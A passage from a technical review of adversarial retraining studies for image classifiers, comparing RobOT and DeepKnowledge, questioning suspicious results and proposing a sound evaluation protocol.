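### Choosing images by their loss

Wang and colleagues designed RobOT to find images that make a model more robust after retraining, instead of images that increase coverage. They reason that adversarial training works by reducing the loss on the most damaging images, so an image's value for retraining should depend on the model's loss on it.

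Some seeds produce high losses much more easily than others, which makes raw losses hard to compare. Wang and colleagues therefore use first-order loss, which estimates how much further an attack could raise the loss within the budget. For an L∞ limit, the formula is

first-order loss = ε × (sum of the absolute slopes) − (sum of each pixel's change × its slope)

If the loss in the four-pixel model is the score with its sign reversed, the slopes are −2, 1, −0.5 and 0.5. With ε = 0.2, the seed's first-order loss is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. A sign step of 0.1 lowers it to 0.4, and a full step of 0.2 lowers it to 0 because no further change within the limit can raise the loss. A low value therefore indicates a strong adversarial example. For L2 limits, Wang and colleagues use only ε times the length of the gradient, which doesn't account for how far the attack has already moved the image.

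Wang and colleagues tried two ways of selecting images. One takes equal numbers from several ranges of first-order loss, and the other takes half from the lowest values and half from the highest. They retrained on 1% to 10% of the available images, which came from FGSM and PGD or from one of three tools that search for high neuron coverage. Their methods improved robustness more than DeepGini did in all but one case. The average advantage ranged from 30% to 85%, depending on the source of the images. These percentages are relative, so if DeepGini improved accuracy by 20 points, a 50% advantage would mean an improvement of 30 points. They did not compare their methods with random selection.

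The RobOT paper compares its image generator with ADAPT, a coverage-guided tool. In 20 minutes, ADAPT produced more images on average (17,864 compared with 13,667), but retraining on them improved robustness by only 34.2%, compared with 51.1% for RobOT's images. This is better evidence against using coverage as a goal than a weak correlation would be, because the comparison measures robustness after retraining.

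Retraining on 10% of the FGSM and PGD images lowered clean accuracy slightly, from 99.02% to 98.95% on MNIST, from 88.84% to 87.13% on SVHN and from 90.39% to 90.13% on CIFAR-10.

### When clean accuracy collapses

Missaoui and colleagues got a very different result. They split each original test set 60:40 and used the larger part to measure clean accuracy. They chose images for retraining from the smaller part, selecting those that strongly activated the neurons DeepKnowledge had identified. For comparison, they also retrained on images chosen using random neurons and on images made with PGD.

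| Network and dataset | Before retraining | PGD images | DeepKnowledge's images | Images chosen using random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 97.75% | 9.74% | 98.84% | 91.69% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 98.10% | 9.32% | 99.04% | 98.89% |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 93.05% | 10.97% | 99.88% | 89.94% |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | 84.51% | 19.58% | 85.12% | 84.18% |
| ResNet18, SVHN | 95.77% | 6.69% | 95.90% | 95.56% |

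After retraining on PGD images, LeNet-1's accuracy was about what random guessing among ten classes would give. The paper calls the drop unsurprising and offers no cause, but RobOT's results show that it is far from normal. There are three obvious possibilities:

- **Wrong labels.** If the program gave each PGD image the network's wrong answer instead of its seed's label, or mixed up the order of the labels, retraining would have taught the network to make errors.
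- **Missing clean images.** The paper says that the new images augmented the training set, but it also refers to retraining on small datasets, which suggests that the network may have trained on the new images alone. This could lower accuracy but is unlikely to reduce it to chance. Mądry and colleagues train only on adversarial images, and their MNIST model still labelled 95.6% of images correctly under FGSM.
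- **Faulty training settings.** Steps that are too large, or PGD images on a different pixel scale from the originals, could make a network give the same answer to everything.

Three of the five results are consistent with a network that gives every image the same label. The MNIST test set has 974 eights among its 10,000 images, so labelling every image "8" would score exactly 9.74%. In the SVHN test set, 19.59% of the images are ones and 6.70% are zeros, within 0.01 percentage points of the other two results. This suggests that the training failed, though any of the three faults might have contributed. *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* trains one model on adversarial samples alone and another on adversarial and ordinary samples together. A similar comparison here would show whether the lack of clean data caused the failure.

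The high scores in the table are also doubtful. The smaller part of the MNIST or CIFAR-10 test set contains 4,000 images, but the paper says the selected sets contain 6,000 and 5,000. If some of those images came from the part used for evaluation, the network was tested on images it had already seen. That might explain how a small LeNet-5 reached 99.88% on CIFAR-10, when the best ordinary classifier Bunzel found reached 99.5%. The table is therefore weak evidence that adversarial images harm a model or that DeepKnowledge's selection improves one.

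### Attacking the retrained model

Wang and colleagues define robustness as accuracy on images made by attacking the model under test. But for their experiments they describe only one validation set per dataset, containing 10,000 FGSM and 10,000 PGD images. If they made that set by attacking the original model, higher accuracy on it after retraining shows only that retraining corrected old errors, as in the four-pixel example.

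The retrained models did much worse on images from the three coverage tools than on the kinds of images in their retraining data. Models retrained on attack images chosen from both ends of the first-order loss scale correctly classified between 76% and 86% of the coverage tools' images on MNIST, but only between 18% and 25% on CIFAR-10.

*Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise* (2025) attacks models again after retraining and tests them on both clean images and the new adversarial ones. But it uses FGSM, which is too weak a test on its own.

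Another 2025 study shows how much the choice of attack can matter. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) introduces RLAB, an attack that needs no access to the model's weights. The researchers retrained models on images from RLAB or one of two other attacks of this type, SimBA and Square Attack, and then tested them against a different attack:

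| Retrained on images from | Attacked with | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| RLAB | SimBA | 7.81% |
| SimBA | RLAB | 88.6% |
| RLAB | Square Attack | 51.61% |
| Square Attack | RLAB | 97.80% |

The study concludes that retraining on RLAB images gives better protection against other attacks. RLAB may also be the strongest of the three attacks, which would make its error rates high whatever images were used for retraining. Either way, a developer who retrained a model on SimBA images and tested it only with SimBA would not have found that RLAB still fooled it almost nine times in ten.

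*QShield* (2026), a study of networks that combine quantum and conventional computing, tests retrained models more thoroughly. It attacks each one directly using several methods, including the two versions of APGD in AutoAttack. For models with a random component, it averages the gradients over ten runs and also tries images made for versions without the randomness.

### A sound protocol

A retraining experiment can avoid most of these problems if the tester takes the following steps in order:

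1. **Split the seeds before attacking them.** Use one group for retraining, another for choosing settings such as the number of epochs, and a third for the final evaluation. For CIFAR-10, the first two groups can come from the 50,000 training images, leaving all 10,000 test images for the evaluation.
2. **Make the retraining images.** Attack the original model at a stated ε, give each altered image its seed's label, and have people check a sample.
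3. **Choose the comparisons.** Besides the selection method under test, include a random selection of the same size from the same pool and a model retrained for the same time without adversarial images.
4. **Retrain every version in the same way.** Start from the same weights, keep the ordinary training images, and repeat the experiment with several random seeds for the training program.
5. **Measure clean accuracy on the evaluation seeds.** If it falls close to chance, check the labels, pixel scale and training settings before drawing any conclusions.
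6. **Attack each finished model afresh.** Use the evaluation seeds, the same ε for every model, and several strong attacks, including at least one that played no part in the retraining. Work out each model's robust accuracy under all the attacks together.
7. **Compare the result with adversarial training.** Train another model by that method at the same ε and report its clean accuracy, robust accuracy and computing time alongside those of the retrained models.
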